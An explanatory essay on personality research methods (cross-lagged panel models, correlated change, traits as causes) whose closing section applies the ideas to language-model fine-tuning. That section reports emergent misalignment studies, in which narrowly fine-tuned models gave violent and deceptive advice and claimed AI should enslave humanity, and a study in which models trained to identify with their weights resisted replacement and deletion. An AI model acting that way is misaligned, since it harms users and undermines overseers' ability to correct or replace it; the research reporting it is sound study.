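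*Are Cross-Lagged Effect Estimates Larger in the Traditional Cross-Lagged Panel Model* explains part of the disagreement mathematically. The traditional model tends to give larger estimates when the stable levels of two variables are strongly associated and the true within-person effects are small. In five studies of self-esteem and depression and 14 of school achievement and academic self-concept, the random-intercept model gave smaller estimates with larger standard errors. A non-significant result from the random-intercept model may therefore mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one.

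*The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) considers the objection that many psychological theories are about long-lasting differences between people, which the newer models prevent from contributing to cross-lagged effects. Hamaker argues that the dispute has focused too narrowly on modelling correlational panel data, and urges psychologists to state their questions more explicitly, think about how quickly a process operates, and consider other designs. Rohrer and Murayama similarly want researchers to define the effect of interest before choosing a model. This advice seems right for research on honesty and kindness. Someone who wants to know how a course in honesty would affect people's kindness might learn more from a randomised trial with two waves than from ten waves of questionnaires.

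### Influences that change over time

A random intercept removes only what stays constant. Suppose that it has removed all the lasting differences between people, and that good and bad spells now affect both honesty and kindness. The spells have a variance of 1 and a carry-over of 0.6 from wave to wave, and each measure also contains independent noise with a variance of 1. Honesty and kindness then correlate at 0.5 within a wave and 0.3 across adjacent waves, and each correlates with itself at 0.3. The same calculation as before gives

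γ_K = (0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.2

Even when neither trait affects the other, a slowly changing mood produces false cross-lagged effects, as a stable trait does. Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues, in *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, found such effects in simulations where lasting states influenced both variables.

Some models include a separate term for measurement error, which helps when the noise comes from measurement. The best known is STARTS (stable trait, autoregressive trait, and state), which is older than the random-intercept model. It needs at least four waves of data and, according to Usami, may need about ten to give stable results. With fewer, it often produces impossible estimates such as negative variances.

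Removing more differences between people is not always better. Some models also give each person their own trend and analyse only the departures from it. If somebody becomes steadily more honest and kind over ten years, the trends contain most of the change that a developmental psychologist wants to explain. Usami warns that removing them discards something valuable along with what is unwanted. *Random Intercepts and Slopes in Longitudinal Models* reports that including personal trends can add bias, because they may themselves be consequences of the variable being studied. It also finds that a random intercept can reduce bias in some conditions but hide slower effects in others.

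### Time lags and individuals

The size of a cross-lagged effect depends on the interval between measurements. Suppose that 80% of any deviation in honesty or kindness carries over to the next day, and that one point of extra honesty adds 0.1 points to the next day's kindness. Over n days, the effect of honesty on later kindness is

n × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.1

This is 0.1 after one day, about 0.2 after four or five days, and 0.005 after 30 days. A daily diary, a weekly survey and a monthly panel could therefore give different but correct results for the same people. Yearly waves would miss this process, but they might detect slower ones that diaries are too short to show.

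The usual random-intercept model also estimates a single cross-lagged effect for everyone, so opposite effects in different people can cancel out, just as Anna's and Ben's correlations did when averaged. To detect this, researchers would need many more measurements of each person, because in a three-wave panel, subtracting a person's average leaves only two independent deviations on each variable.

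## Whether traits change together over years

People can become more honest between the ages of 20 and 40, and psychologists would like to know whether those who do also tend to become kinder. They study such questions by following large groups of people for years and calculating *correlated change*, which is how strongly people who change more than others on one trait also tend to change more on another. Most of this research uses the Big Five, so it covers kindness only as part of agreeableness and hardly covers honesty at all.

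### How researchers estimate it

Suppose a panel study measures honesty (H) and kindness (K) twice. Person i's changes are

ΔH_i = H_i2 − H_i1

ΔK_i = K_i2 − K_i1

and correlated change is the correlation between ΔH and ΔK across everyone in the study. This is a hybrid of the two levels. Each change happened inside one person, but the correlation compares different people. Nobody has a correlation of their own, because each person contributes only one pair of changes.

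The correlation also does not reflect the average change. Suppose three people's honesty rises by 1, 2 and 3 points over ten years, while their kindness falls by 3, 2 and 1 points. The correlation between the changes is a perfect 1, because the people who gained more honesty lost less kindness, but all three became more honest and less kind. If each had gained two points on both traits, there would be no differences in change to correlate, even though both traits had risen together in everyone.

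Measurement error is a bigger problem for changes than for levels, because a difference between two scores contains the errors of both. Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.6 and people's scores correlate at 0.5 between the waves. Then only (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 20% of the variance in the difference scores is real change. If the real changes in two such traits correlate at 0.6, the observed changes will correlate at only 0.12. A correlation of 0.6 between the traits' levels would fall only to 0.36.

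Latent change score models reduce this problem by using the separate items of a questionnaire to estimate an error-free factor at each wave. They treat the later factor as the earlier one plus a change,

η_i2 = η_i1 + Δη_i

and estimate how the changes in two traits correlate. With three or more waves, researchers can instead fit a growth model, which gives each person a starting level and a slope for each trait, and correlate the slopes. A growth model has to assume a shape for the change, such as a straight line.

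### How large it is

*Correlated personality change across time and age* (Olaru and Allemand, 2021) reviews the earlier studies and adds two large American panels, MIDUS (Midlife in the United States), with 3,250 people aged 20 to 74 at the start, and the Health and Retirement Study, with 4,145 mostly older people. The table compares the average correlation between traits at the first wave with the average correlation between changes in traits, ignoring minus signs.

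| Sample | Interval | Levels | Changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults aged 42 to 46 | 4 years | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Adults aged 60 to 64 | 4 years | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| The same older group, without neuroticism | 12 years | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Young adults, without openness | 15 years | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| People aged 81 | 6 years | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 14,886 Germans aged 17 to 96 | 4 years | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| MIDUS, without neuroticism | 9 and 18 years | 0.47 | 0.60 |
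| Health and Retirement Study, without neuroticism | 4, 8 and 12 years | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The first three rows come from Allemand and colleagues, who published the first study in 2007 and followed up the older group in *Long-term correlated change in personality traits in old age* (2008). The German figures come from *Correlated change of Big Five personality traits across the lifespan* (Klimstra, Bleidorn and colleagues, 2013). In every row, changes correlate about as strongly as levels do, or somewhat more strongly. The pairs of traits with the most strongly correlated levels usually also have the most strongly correlated changes. In the German panel, extraversion and openness had the highest correlation between levels (0.37) and between changes (0.26), followed by agreeableness and conscientiousness (0.32 and 0.25).

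The absolute size varies much more, partly because of measurement. Klimstra and colleagues measured each trait with only three questions, with reliabilities between 0.51 and 0.66, and used ordinary scale scores. They correlated the parts of two traits' 2009 scores that the 2005 scores did not predict, and measurement error weakens such correlations just as it weakens correlations between simple differences. Olaru and Allemand used latent change scores, which correct for measurement error, so their much higher figures are probably closer to the true correlations between changes in what people report about themselves.

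Soto and John followed 125 women from the age of 21 to 61 and found no significant correlations between changes in different traits. With so few people, a correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be significant, so they would usually have missed one of the size found in Germany. The results for neuroticism are harder to explain. In Allemand's older group, changes in neuroticism correlated at about −0.44 with changes in the other traits over four years but at close to zero over twelve. In the two American panels, these correlations were weak over every interval.

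Even when changes in two traits are highly correlated, many people don't follow the pattern. In MIDUS, changes in agreeableness and conscientiousness over 18 years correlated at 0.58. If the changes are jointly normal, about 30% of people rose more than average on one of these traits and less than average on the other. At the German correlation of 0.25, the share would be about 42%.

### Why changes and levels correlate so similarly

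Olaru and Allemand suggest that people's trait levels may be the sum of their past changes. Suppose everybody starts out the same and two traits change each year. Each trait's change has variance v across people, the two changes correlate at ρ, and neither is related to changes in earlier years. After T years, each trait has variance Tv and their covariance is Tρv, so the traits correlate at ρ, as the yearly changes do. If people develop roughly this way, a survey is a reasonable guide to which traits will change together over the following decades, at least across people.

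However, something much less interesting could produce the same match. Olaru and Allemand simulated two scales that measured unrelated traits but also shared a component, which could be a real common influence or just a habit of answering. If s is the shared component's proportion of the variance, q its correlation with itself between the waves, and p the same for the unrelated traits, then the two scales correlate at s within a wave and their changes correlate at

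r_Δ = s(1 − q) / [s(1 − q) + (1 − s)(1 − p)]

If the shared component is as stable as the traits (q = p), the correlation between changes equals s, the correlation between levels. If the shared component never changes (q = 1), the changes are uncorrelated, however strongly the scales correlate in a survey.

With this formula, a shared component with a retest correlation of about 0.70 and separate traits with retest correlations of about 0.85 would roughly reproduce the results for eight-year changes in the Health and Retirement Study. Some response habits are about as stable as that shared component. Olaru and Allemand cite retest correlations of 0.56 to 0.77, over intervals of at least a year, for the tendency to agree with any statement. The similarity between levels and changes therefore helps little in deciding what the traits have in common.

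### Testing the explanations

Shared life events might explain why some traits change together. According to the social investment principle, taking on adult roles such as a job or a family makes people more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic. Klimstra and colleagues found that these three traits changed together more than pairs with no proposed common cause, especially between the ages of 25 and 45 and around 65, when many people take on such roles or retire. But most of the difference came from the link between agreeableness and conscientiousness. Changes in emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) correlated with changes in those two traits at only 0.09 and 0.08. Changes in extraversion and conscientiousness, which the principle doesn't predict will change together, correlated at 0.16. Klimstra and colleagues also compared age groups, not people who had and hadn't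 married or retired. Olaru and Allemand leave specific events to future research.

Maturation can explain correlated change only if people mature at different rates, since a gain that everyone shares drops out of the correlation. A sample of mixed ages might create such differences artificially. If 25-year-olds are quickly becoming both more agreeable and more conscientious while 60-year-olds stay the same, the changes will correlate across the whole sample even if they are unrelated at any given age. Olaru and Allemand therefore estimated the correlations separately at each age, giving the most weight to participants close to it. In MIDUS, the average correlation between nine-year changes in the four traits other than neuroticism was 0.41 at age 25 and rose to 0.76 by 65. So a mixture of ages doesn't explain the result, but it could still arise because people of the same age mature at different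 rates.

The rise with age may partly reflect how well people distinguish between the questions. Klimstra and colleagues also studied 174 adolescents between the ages of 12 and 17, and found that changes in different traits correlated less in the half with higher verbal ability, and also in the half with higher non-verbal ability. They suggest that cognitive decline might make traits appear to change together in old age, though they did not test this.

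Rating bias is a serious possibility in the American panels, because almost all their adjectives for extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness are favourable, such as *warm*, *lively* and *responsible*. Someone who starts agreeing more readily with every adjective, or describing themselves more flatteringly, will seem to rise on all four traits. Agreeing more readily would also raise neuroticism scores, while self-flattery would lower them, so together they could produce the weak correlations for neuroticism. But the tendency to agree seems to account for only about 5% of the variance in scale scores, and Allemand and colleagues also found correlated change with a longer questionnaire whose items were more balanced.

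A changing self-image is harder to rule out, because it could affect any self-report. Someone whose self-esteem rises over ten years may start to call themselves kinder, more diligent and more imaginative without behaving any differently. Researchers can check for this by asking other people to rate the person too. *Refining the maturity principle of personality development by examining facets, close others, and comaturation* (Schwaba, Bleidorn and colleagues, 2022) studied American adults aged 30 to 70. Two people close to each participant rated them twice, 11 to 16 years apart. The sample shrank from 1,785 at the first wave to 401 at the second. Changes in psychologically healthy facets of the broad traits correlated only slightly with one another, but more strongly in the ratings by others than in the self-ratings.

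This counts against the idea that correlated change comes mainly from changes in how people see themselves, which should have produced the opposite result. It doesn't rule out bias, because a husband who has grown fonder of his wife may rate her more highly on everything. The small correlations also suggest that the very high figures for broad traits in the American panels may not apply to narrower characteristics. When Allemand and Martin reviewed the field in *On Correlated Change in Personality* (2016), they had only a few studies to draw on, with conflicting results. Studies since then provide better evidence about the size of correlated change than about its causes.

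### The same structure with different trajectories

Researchers can also use repeated yearly ratings to test whether Big Five items group together in the same way within people as between them. Michael Grosz did this in *Can the Big Five Explain Both Interindividual Differences and Intraindividual Changes* (2020), using 11 years of data from 12,901 members of a Dutch household panel, whose average age at the start was 42. He fitted the common and unique trait-state model, which separates people's lasting levels from their deviations from those levels, and found the Big Five structure in both. Earlier researchers who did not separate the two were apparently not badly misled about the Big Five. Like the multilevel results from diaries, this finding describes the average structure within people.

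Grosz also inferred that the items share variance because of latent dimensions, not because of a network of components influencing one another. I find this inference less convincing than the result itself. Olaru and Allemand describe how a network could also make changes in the items correlate in the same pattern as their levels. For example, someone who likes people goes to more social events, enjoys them, and comes to like people more. If such influences work similarly in everyone, they could link the same items both across people and over time. Grosz (2025) later argued, in *The Big Five Personality Traits Are Composites Rather Than Common Causes*, that the five traits are summaries of many characteristics that also affect one another directly.

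Other panel data seem at first to contradict the idea that the items of a trait change together. Seifert, Rohrer and Schmukle (2023), in *Using Within-Person Change in Three Large Panel Studies to Estimate Personality Age Trajectories*, analysed more than 48,000 people in Australia, Germany and the Netherlands over 12 to 14 years. They used fixed-effects regression, so they compared each person only with the same person at other ages. On average, neuroticism fell in all three countries and conscientiousness rose in young adulthood, but single items often went their own way:

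- In Australia, most agreeableness items rose until about the age of 40, but people also became more likely to call themselves harsh.
- In Germany, people worried less as they got older, yet in old age they also felt less relaxed and less able to handle stress.
- In the Netherlands, people became less likely to say that they insulted others, while the other agreeableness items tended to fall.

Both findings can be true because a factor model describes whose scores rise or fall relative to the average, while an age trajectory describes the average itself. Suppose that over twenty years ratings of *considerate* rise by 0.3 points on average and ratings of *forgiving* fall by 0.3. A person who becomes more agreeable than expected might gain 0.8 on *considerate* and 0.2 on *forgiving*, which is 0.5 above the average change on each. A person who becomes less agreeable than expected might lose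 0.2 and 0.8, which is 0.5 below it. Relative to their averages, the two items move together, as items of one factor should, even though the averages move in opposite directions. Grosz's model allows for this by giving each item its own average at every wave.

The tests by Seifert and colleagues fit this explanation. The loadings of each trait's items were practically the same at different ages and in different years. The items' intercepts clearly differed in Australia and Germany, and the Dutch result was ambiguous. When they analysed one trait at a time, the same factor structure generally held between and within people. A model of all five traits together fitted poorly in all three panels, and they note that Grosz had similar results. It would therefore be too strong to say that the Big Five describe either level closely. To their surprise, the five-factor model fitted somewhat better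 within people than between them. But some measures of fit give better values when items correlate weakly, so this may not mean that the Big Five describe change better than they describe differences between people.

A trait's average can therefore be a poor guide to one particular behaviour. In the German questionnaire, agreeableness includes both being considerate and kind and being able to forgive. As Germans aged, they scored higher on kindness but lower on forgiveness.

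## Whether a trait factor is a cause inside a person

Most factor models of personality come from surveys that compare people, and whether a trait does anything inside one person is a separate question. When a woman spends her Saturday helping a neighbour move house, her friends may say she did it because she is agreeable. Factor models seem to support this explanation because psychologists draw them with arrows running from agreeableness to answers such as *helpful* and *considerate*.

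### Two causal claims

Psychologists call an unobserved variable such as a factor a latent variable. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), distinguish two claims about what such a variable causes:

- Differences in agreeableness between people cause differences in their answers.
- This woman's level of agreeableness causes her own answers.

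An example from intelligence testing shows how the claims differ. Suppose that people at John's level of intelligence have a 0.70 probability of correctly answering 2 + 2. This could mean that John himself would get it right 70% of the time if he could try repeatedly without remembering his earlier attempts. It could also mean that 70% of the people at his level would always get it right and the other 30% never would. If each person takes the test only once, the data look the same in both cases.

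To draw conclusions about John from group data, a researcher has to assume that the same measurement model holds within each person as between people. This assumption is called local homogeneity. Ellis and Van den Wollenberg showed in 1993 that it doesn't follow from the other assumptions of a latent variable model.

### Why a survey supports only the first claim

Borsboom and colleagues consider the claim about differences between people defensible. People differ in their expected answers if and only if they differ in the factor. One remaining problem is circularity, because researchers can usually identify the factor only through the answers it is supposed to cause.

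Borsboom and colleagues reject the claim about the individual, at least as a conclusion from surveys. A cause has to vary together with its effect, but the standard model gives each person a single fixed level of the factor. They argue that imagining a different level for one person doesn't solve this, because it still relies on a comparison between people. When we say that Einstein would have scored lower on an IQ test if he had been less intelligent, we are using our knowledge that less intelligent people get lower scores and imagining one of them in his place.

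If Einstein had been taller, he could have reached a higher shelf. We could check this by giving him platform shoes, which would let him reach the same shelves as a taller man. Nobody has shown that intelligence or agreeableness works like this.

The point about fixed levels is less convincing on its own. A man's short-sightedness may stay the same for years and still cause him to misread road signs. We can be confident of that because he reads them correctly when he puts on glasses. A survey provides no comparable evidence of what would happen if somebody's level of a trait changed. Borsboom and colleagues accept that intelligence, understood in some other way, might be a cause within people. They argue only that a model of differences between people can't establish this, however often its results are replicated.

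They also describe how Einstein might continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He looks at the numbers, tries some rules, realises each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence is not one of the steps. Similarly, the woman might see her neighbour struggling with a sofa, remember an old favour, feel sympathetic and offer to help, much as in Mischel and Shoda's processing system. If we used "agreeableness" as shorthand for whatever led her to help, the word would refer to different processes in different people. The explanation would then be true of everyone, so it would tell us little about any particular person.

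### From the group to the individual

Borsboom and colleagues classify psychological variables by what researchers would find if they measured individuals repeatedly.

| Type of variable | Structure within individuals | Possible example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locally homogeneous | The same in everyone, and the same as across people | Arousal, if people calm down along the same dimension on which calm and excited people differ |
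| Locally heterogeneous | Different in different people | Attitudes, if good and bad feelings about something are opposites for some people and independent for others |
| Locally irrelevant | None, because a person's answers vary only through error | A perfectly stable trait |

Surveys can test theories about individual processes only when a variable is locally homogeneous. A perfectly stable trait could still be very useful for predicting who will make a good nurse, so calling it "irrelevant" is not a criticism.

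Agreeableness is hard to classify. If it were perfectly stable, a person's ratings of *helpful* and *considerate* would be uncorrelated across days, but they seem to be correlated in the diaries collected by Borkenau and Ostendorf. Differences between individual diaries suggest that agreeableness is heterogeneous, although some of those differences are probably sampling error.

When one person's score changes, the trait that changed may not be the one that differs between people. Suppose Hank's agreeableness score rises by 10 points in a year, and he also scores 10 points higher than Jane. In *Theoretical Equivalence, Measurement Invariance, and the Idiographic Filter*, Borsboom and Dolan (2007) argue that we can treat both differences as reflecting the same attribute only if the questionnaire satisfies strict measurement invariance across individuals. Researchers also have to model changes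 in Hank's average level, because a model of his fluctuations around that average leaves out the kind of difference that separates him from Jane.

The attribute doesn't need to have the same effects in everyone. Borsboom and Dolan joke that alcohol makes one of them more sociable and the other less, though drinking and sociability are the same things in both men. So two people could be agreeable in the same sense, and one might become more honest as he became more agreeable while the other became less honest.

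### Racing ability

*The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom, Kievit, Cervone and Hood, 2009) argues that the gap between the two levels may be permanent. Borsboom and colleagues imagine cars, bicycles and horse carriages racing on several tracks. Vehicles that do well on one track tend to do well on the others, so a factor analyst would find a general factor of racing ability. The factor is real in the sense that a Ferrari does have more racing ability than a carriage. But a mechanic who took the vehicles apart would find engines, pedals and horses, and no common part that makes some vehicles faster than others.

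They expect most psychological traits to be like this. We call someone extraverted because of what she would do, such as choosing a party over an evening with a book. Many different inner processes could lead to that choice, and many different histories could have produced those processes. Philosophers say that the trait *supervenes* on the processes: two people can't differ in the trait without differing in some process, but they can have the same level of the trait with different processes. The same is true of test scores, since there are 252 ways to get exactly five questions right on a ten-question test.

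Their real-world example is chess. Two players with the same rating may win in different ways, one through knowledge of standard positions and the other through intuition and creativity. They also cite a study in which experts and amateurs used different brain regions while playing against a computer. That study is weaker support for their argument because it compared players of different strength. It suggests that the process changes as people improve, but it doesn't test whether equally good players think differently.

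They also claim that, outside the most basic laboratory tasks, any theory of processes within people is compatible with any theory of differences between them. This seems too strong. In Borsboom's later work with Haslbeck, a survey of different people gave modellers a reason to revise their theory of panic attacks. And if all the vehicles in the race had petrol engines, engine size might explain most of the differences in speed. Researchers have to find out how many different processes lie behind agreeableness.

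### The case for traits as causes

Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, two of the best-known advocates of the five-factor model, treat traits as causes in individuals. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues quote their statement that "E causes party-going in individuals", where E is extraversion.

There is a good case for this view. Broad traits are fairly stable over several years, different observers partly agree about them, and they correlate with many life outcomes. Relatives resemble one another in personality, mostly for genetic reasons. Something inside people is probably responsible for these patterns.

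Explaining an action by a disposition can also be informative. If a vase broke because it was fragile, we learn that an ordinary vase would probably have survived the same knock. If the woman helped her neighbour because she is agreeable, she probably wasn't doing it for money, and she would probably have helped someone else. These are claims about her, even if we don't know what makes her agreeable.

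McCrae and Costa's position is strongest if the disposition has a biological basis. Wilt and colleagues (2012) agree that psychologists shouldn't treat the factors as things in the head, but they point to theories by Eysenck, Gray and Depue in which differences in the nervous system link genes to the major dimensions of personality. Suppose one part of the nervous system controls how strongly a person responds to rewards. If it were more responsive, the person might be more talkative, adventurous and cheerful, and a drug that made it less responsive would reduce all three. Its responsiveness would then be a common cause inside the person, and the questionnaire would measure it indirectly.

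Daniel Cervone has long objected to inferring inner structures from trait scores. The chapter on racing ability, which he wrote with three others, compares traits with the "sportiness" of cars. Sporty cars may have more cylinders and fewer seats than other cars, so an inspection would certainly find mechanical differences. But sportiness is not a component, and it isn't part of an explanation of how a car works. Similarly, psychologists often find that extraverts and introverts respond differently in the laboratory, but this doesn't show that extraversion is a mechanism. They would need to show that the same system differs in most extraverts, and that altering it in one person changes the behaviours that make up the trait.

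That evidence is mostly missing for the broad traits. Mõttus, Wood and colleagues write in *Descriptive, predictive and explanatory personality research* (2020) that researchers know of few genetic variants, brain systems or experiences that contribute to one broad trait and not to others.

### Behaviours that sustain one another

Traits might also correlate without any common cause. Cramer and colleagues (2012), in *Dimensions of normal personality as networks in search of equilibrium*, propose that a trait is a network of thoughts, feelings and behaviours that affect one another directly. Their subtitle gives the example that "you can't like parties if you don't like people". On this view, extraversion is related to liking parties as a flock is to its birds. The flock is real, but it consists of the birds' coordinated movements and does not cause them. In a rejoinder to their critics, *Measurable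 like temperature or mereological like flocking?* (2012), they contrast this with the view of a trait as something like temperature, which exists apart from the thermometers that measure it. ("Mereological" means concerning parts and wholes.)

Han van der Maas and colleagues had suggested something similar for intelligence in 2006. In their mutualism model, abilities help one another to grow. For example, a child with a good memory learns more words, and knowing more words makes it easier to remember what people say. Once growth has levelled off, each ability settles at

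x_i = c_i + Σ_j m_ij · x_j

where c_i is the level that ability i would reach by itself and m_ij is how much it benefits from ability j. Even if the c_i are unrelated across people, positive values of m_ij make the abilities correlate, and a factor analyst will find a general factor. The equation contains no general intelligence.

### The same correlation, different interventions

We can apply both ideas to honesty (H) and kindness (K). Suppose that each of the following models holds within every person, and that both traits have a variance of 1 across people. In the first model, a common cause F affects both traits:

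H = 0.68·F + e_H

K = 0.68·F + e_K

If F has a variance of 1 and the remaining terms are independent, honesty and kindness correlate at 0.68², or about 0.46, as in the study by Helzer and colleagues.

In the second model, the traits affect each other:

H = c_H + m·K

K = c_K + m·H

Solving the two equations gives

H = (c_H + m·c_K) / (1 − m²)

K = (c_K + m·c_H) / (1 − m²)

If c_H and c_K are independent across people and equally variable, the correlation is 2m/(1 + m²), which is also 0.46 when m is 0.244. A third possibility is that honesty affects kindness but not the reverse, with an effect of 0.46.

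Now suppose a course raises somebody's honesty by one point and keeps it there, without directly affecting anything else. The table shows the results of this course and of a similar one in kindness.

| Model | Correlation across people | Change in kindness after the honesty course | Change in honesty after the kindness course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common cause | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual influence | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
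| Honesty affects kindness | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |

If honesty and kindness have a common cause, F, training honesty alone won't make the person kinder. The course would have to change F to do that. If the traits influence each other, kindness does rise, but only by about half as much as we might expect from the correlation, because part of the correlation comes from the effect of kindness on honesty.

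More variables don't necessarily help a survey distinguish these models. Suppose that each of six moral traits has an effect of only 0.11 on each of the others. Every pair would then correlate at 0.46, and a one-factor model with loadings of 0.68 would fit the correlations perfectly, even though the factor did not exist. Raising honesty by one point would raise each of the other five traits by about 0.20.

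Schimmack and Gere (2012), in *The Utility of Network Analysis for Personality Psychology*, object that network analysis only describes associations and can't test causal hypotheses. They add that it doesn't test whether something outside the network, such as a disposition, influences the behaviours in it. Both criticisms are fair when the network comes from a survey. They recommend structural equation modelling, in which researchers specify causal equations and test whether the implied covariances match the data. But this method has a similar weakness, since the three models in the table are all structural equation models and fit the correlation of 0.46 equally well.

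### Broad factors as summaries

Mõttus and colleagues doubt that researchers should look for a single explanation at the level of the Big Five. They regard the five factors as one level in a hierarchy, with broader groupings above them and, below them, facets and then "nuances", which are so narrow that a single questionnaire item may measure one. Nuances are also stable over years and partly heritable, and different observers agree about them to some extent. By one estimate, the broad traits and their facets account for less than half of the error-free variance in a typical Big Five item.

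On one questionnaire's assertiveness scale, older people were more likely than younger ones to take charge of situations, but less likely to make others do things. Averaging the scale's items would hide both differences. In the same research, individual items contained more than twice as much information about age as the five broad traits did.

If agreeableness is a summary, it can still help describe people and predict their behaviour. But asking what causes it may be like asking what causes a high cost of living. Mõttus and colleagues suspect that many broad traits have no individual causes that researchers could isolate and change. They are more hopeful about finding causes of specific behaviours in specific contexts, though they expect even those causes to be complicated and to differ between people.

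Their view is compatible with a network model, in which the network's overall state also summarizes its parts. It is harder to reconcile with McCrae and Costa's view, unless the broad traits turn out to have specific biological causes.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Randomised experiments are the most direct test. Researchers could train one group in honesty and another in kindness, then measure both traits in everyone. If neither kind of training affected the trait it didn't target, that would count against mutual influence. If both did, the result would be harder to interpret, because honesty training might make people care more about others, and so change a common cause of both traits.

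Measuring many behaviours would help distinguish a common cause from behaviours that influence one another. If a course works only by changing a common cause, every behaviour should change in proportion to its loading, including those that nobody practised. If the behaviours influence one another, the one people practised should change first and most, and the others should follow. Researchers would therefore need to measure people often during the course, not just at the end.

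Diary studies without an intervention are less decisive, because a slowly changing mood can also make honesty on one day predict kindness on the next. Grosz found the same factors within people as between them, but a network could produce that result too.

Comparisons with outside variables can rule out the simplest common-cause explanation. If ageing affected *considerate* and *forgiving* only through agreeableness, both should rise or both should fall. Among the Germans studied by Seifert and colleagues, one rose and the other fell. Agreeableness could still be a cause of both, but ageing must also affect at least one of them in some other way.

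Even a good experiment that compares groups would estimate only an average effect. To find out whether the effect is the same for everyone, researchers could ask each person to practise honesty in some randomly chosen weeks and not in others, then compare that person's kindness in the two sets of weeks. This would work for a habit that people can start and stop, but not for a lesson that changes them permanently.

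## What fine-tuning experiments change in a language model

Researchers can seldom train one trait in a person and then measure all the others, but they can do this fairly easily with language models. These experiments help answer whether fine-tuning resembles a change within one person, such as becoming less honest in middle age, or replacing that person with another. The answer depends partly on what we count as the individual.

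### What counts as the same model

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train them to produce a default character, the helpful assistant, and the same weights run in many conversations at once. "The individual" could be the weights, the character, or a single conversation.

| Individual | What fine-tuning does to it | Variation within it |
| --- | --- | --- |
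| The weights | Alters it, or creates a new one if the exact numbers define it | Differences between conversations, topics and instructions |
| The assistant character | Alters it if most of its dispositions survive, replaces it if they don't | Differences between situations while that character is active |
| One conversation | Nothing, because every later conversation is a new individual | Changes from one turn to the next |

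*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares sudden changes of character in a conversation with the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod passed through his brain. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but we normally think of him as the same man before and after the injury. Beckmann and Butlin point out that we may think this because he kept the same body, which matters less for software. Gage also kept his memories, and a model that changes character mid-conversation likewise keeps access to what it computed earlier. Fine-tuning, however, transfers nothing from one conversation to another.

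Fine-tuning can change a model's view of its own identity, as it can change other dispositions, so asking the model doesn't settle what it is. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on short dialogues that defined "I" as the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or values. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace and delete those weights. When Hao and Ho described an identical copy running elsewhere, models that identified with their goal called it themselves in 80% of answers, while models that identified with the running process never did.

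For a developer, the weights are the most practical choice, because developers train and release them as a unit. The comparison with people is still loose. Many of the experiments below use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Deleting the additions restores the original model exactly, but the effects of therapy on a person can't be removed this way.

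### What each reading predicts

If fine-tuning resembles change within a person, its effects should grow with the amount of training, differ from trait to trait, and appear in some situations more than others. If it produces a new individual, many traits should change together into a recognisable combination. A third possibility, with no close human parallel, is that training pushes the model's internal activity in a direction that affects many traits at once, whatever the training examples were about.

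These predictions overlap. Suppose that the original assistant scores 9 for honesty and 8 for kindness, and that after fine-tuning, a different character with scores of 2 and 3 takes over in a share p of conversations. The average scores are then

honesty = 9 − 7p

kindness = 8 − 5p

Both averages fall smoothly as p rises, even though no single conversation contains a slightly less honest assistant, so a gradual change in averages is compatible with replacement. When p is 0.2, the averages are 7.6 and 7.0, which could also come from a single character that had become a little worse. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to check whether honesty and kindness are low in the same conversations. Their covariance across conversations is 0.2 × 0.8 × 7 × 5 = 5.6 in the mixture, and zero for the single character if its two scores vary independently around their averages.

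### Does narrow training produce a whole new character?

The best-known evidence for a package of traits is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the model then gave violent and deceptive advice on subjects unrelated to programming, while models trained on secure code did not.

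A journal version followed in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. The effect was surprisingly broad, but if a new character had fully replaced the assistant, it should have appeared in more than a fifth of the answers. The same insecure code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational.

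Misalignment seems to bring some dishonesty with it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest then raised its honesty score to 79.4%, well above where it had started, but 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned. Correcting the dishonesty therefore only partly corrected the misalignment.

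Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether misaligned models also describe themselves as misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six kinds of bad data. They asked each resulting model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that got at least one harmful answer. They also showed each model 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more.

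| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row coherent and the others inverted. The difference also appeared when each model had to pick out its own answer from a pair. The model trained on financial advice recognised 99% of its very harmful answers, while the one trained on insecure code recognised only 14% of its own very harmful answers but 97% of its harmless ones. The same two groups appeared less sharply in a larger Llama model.

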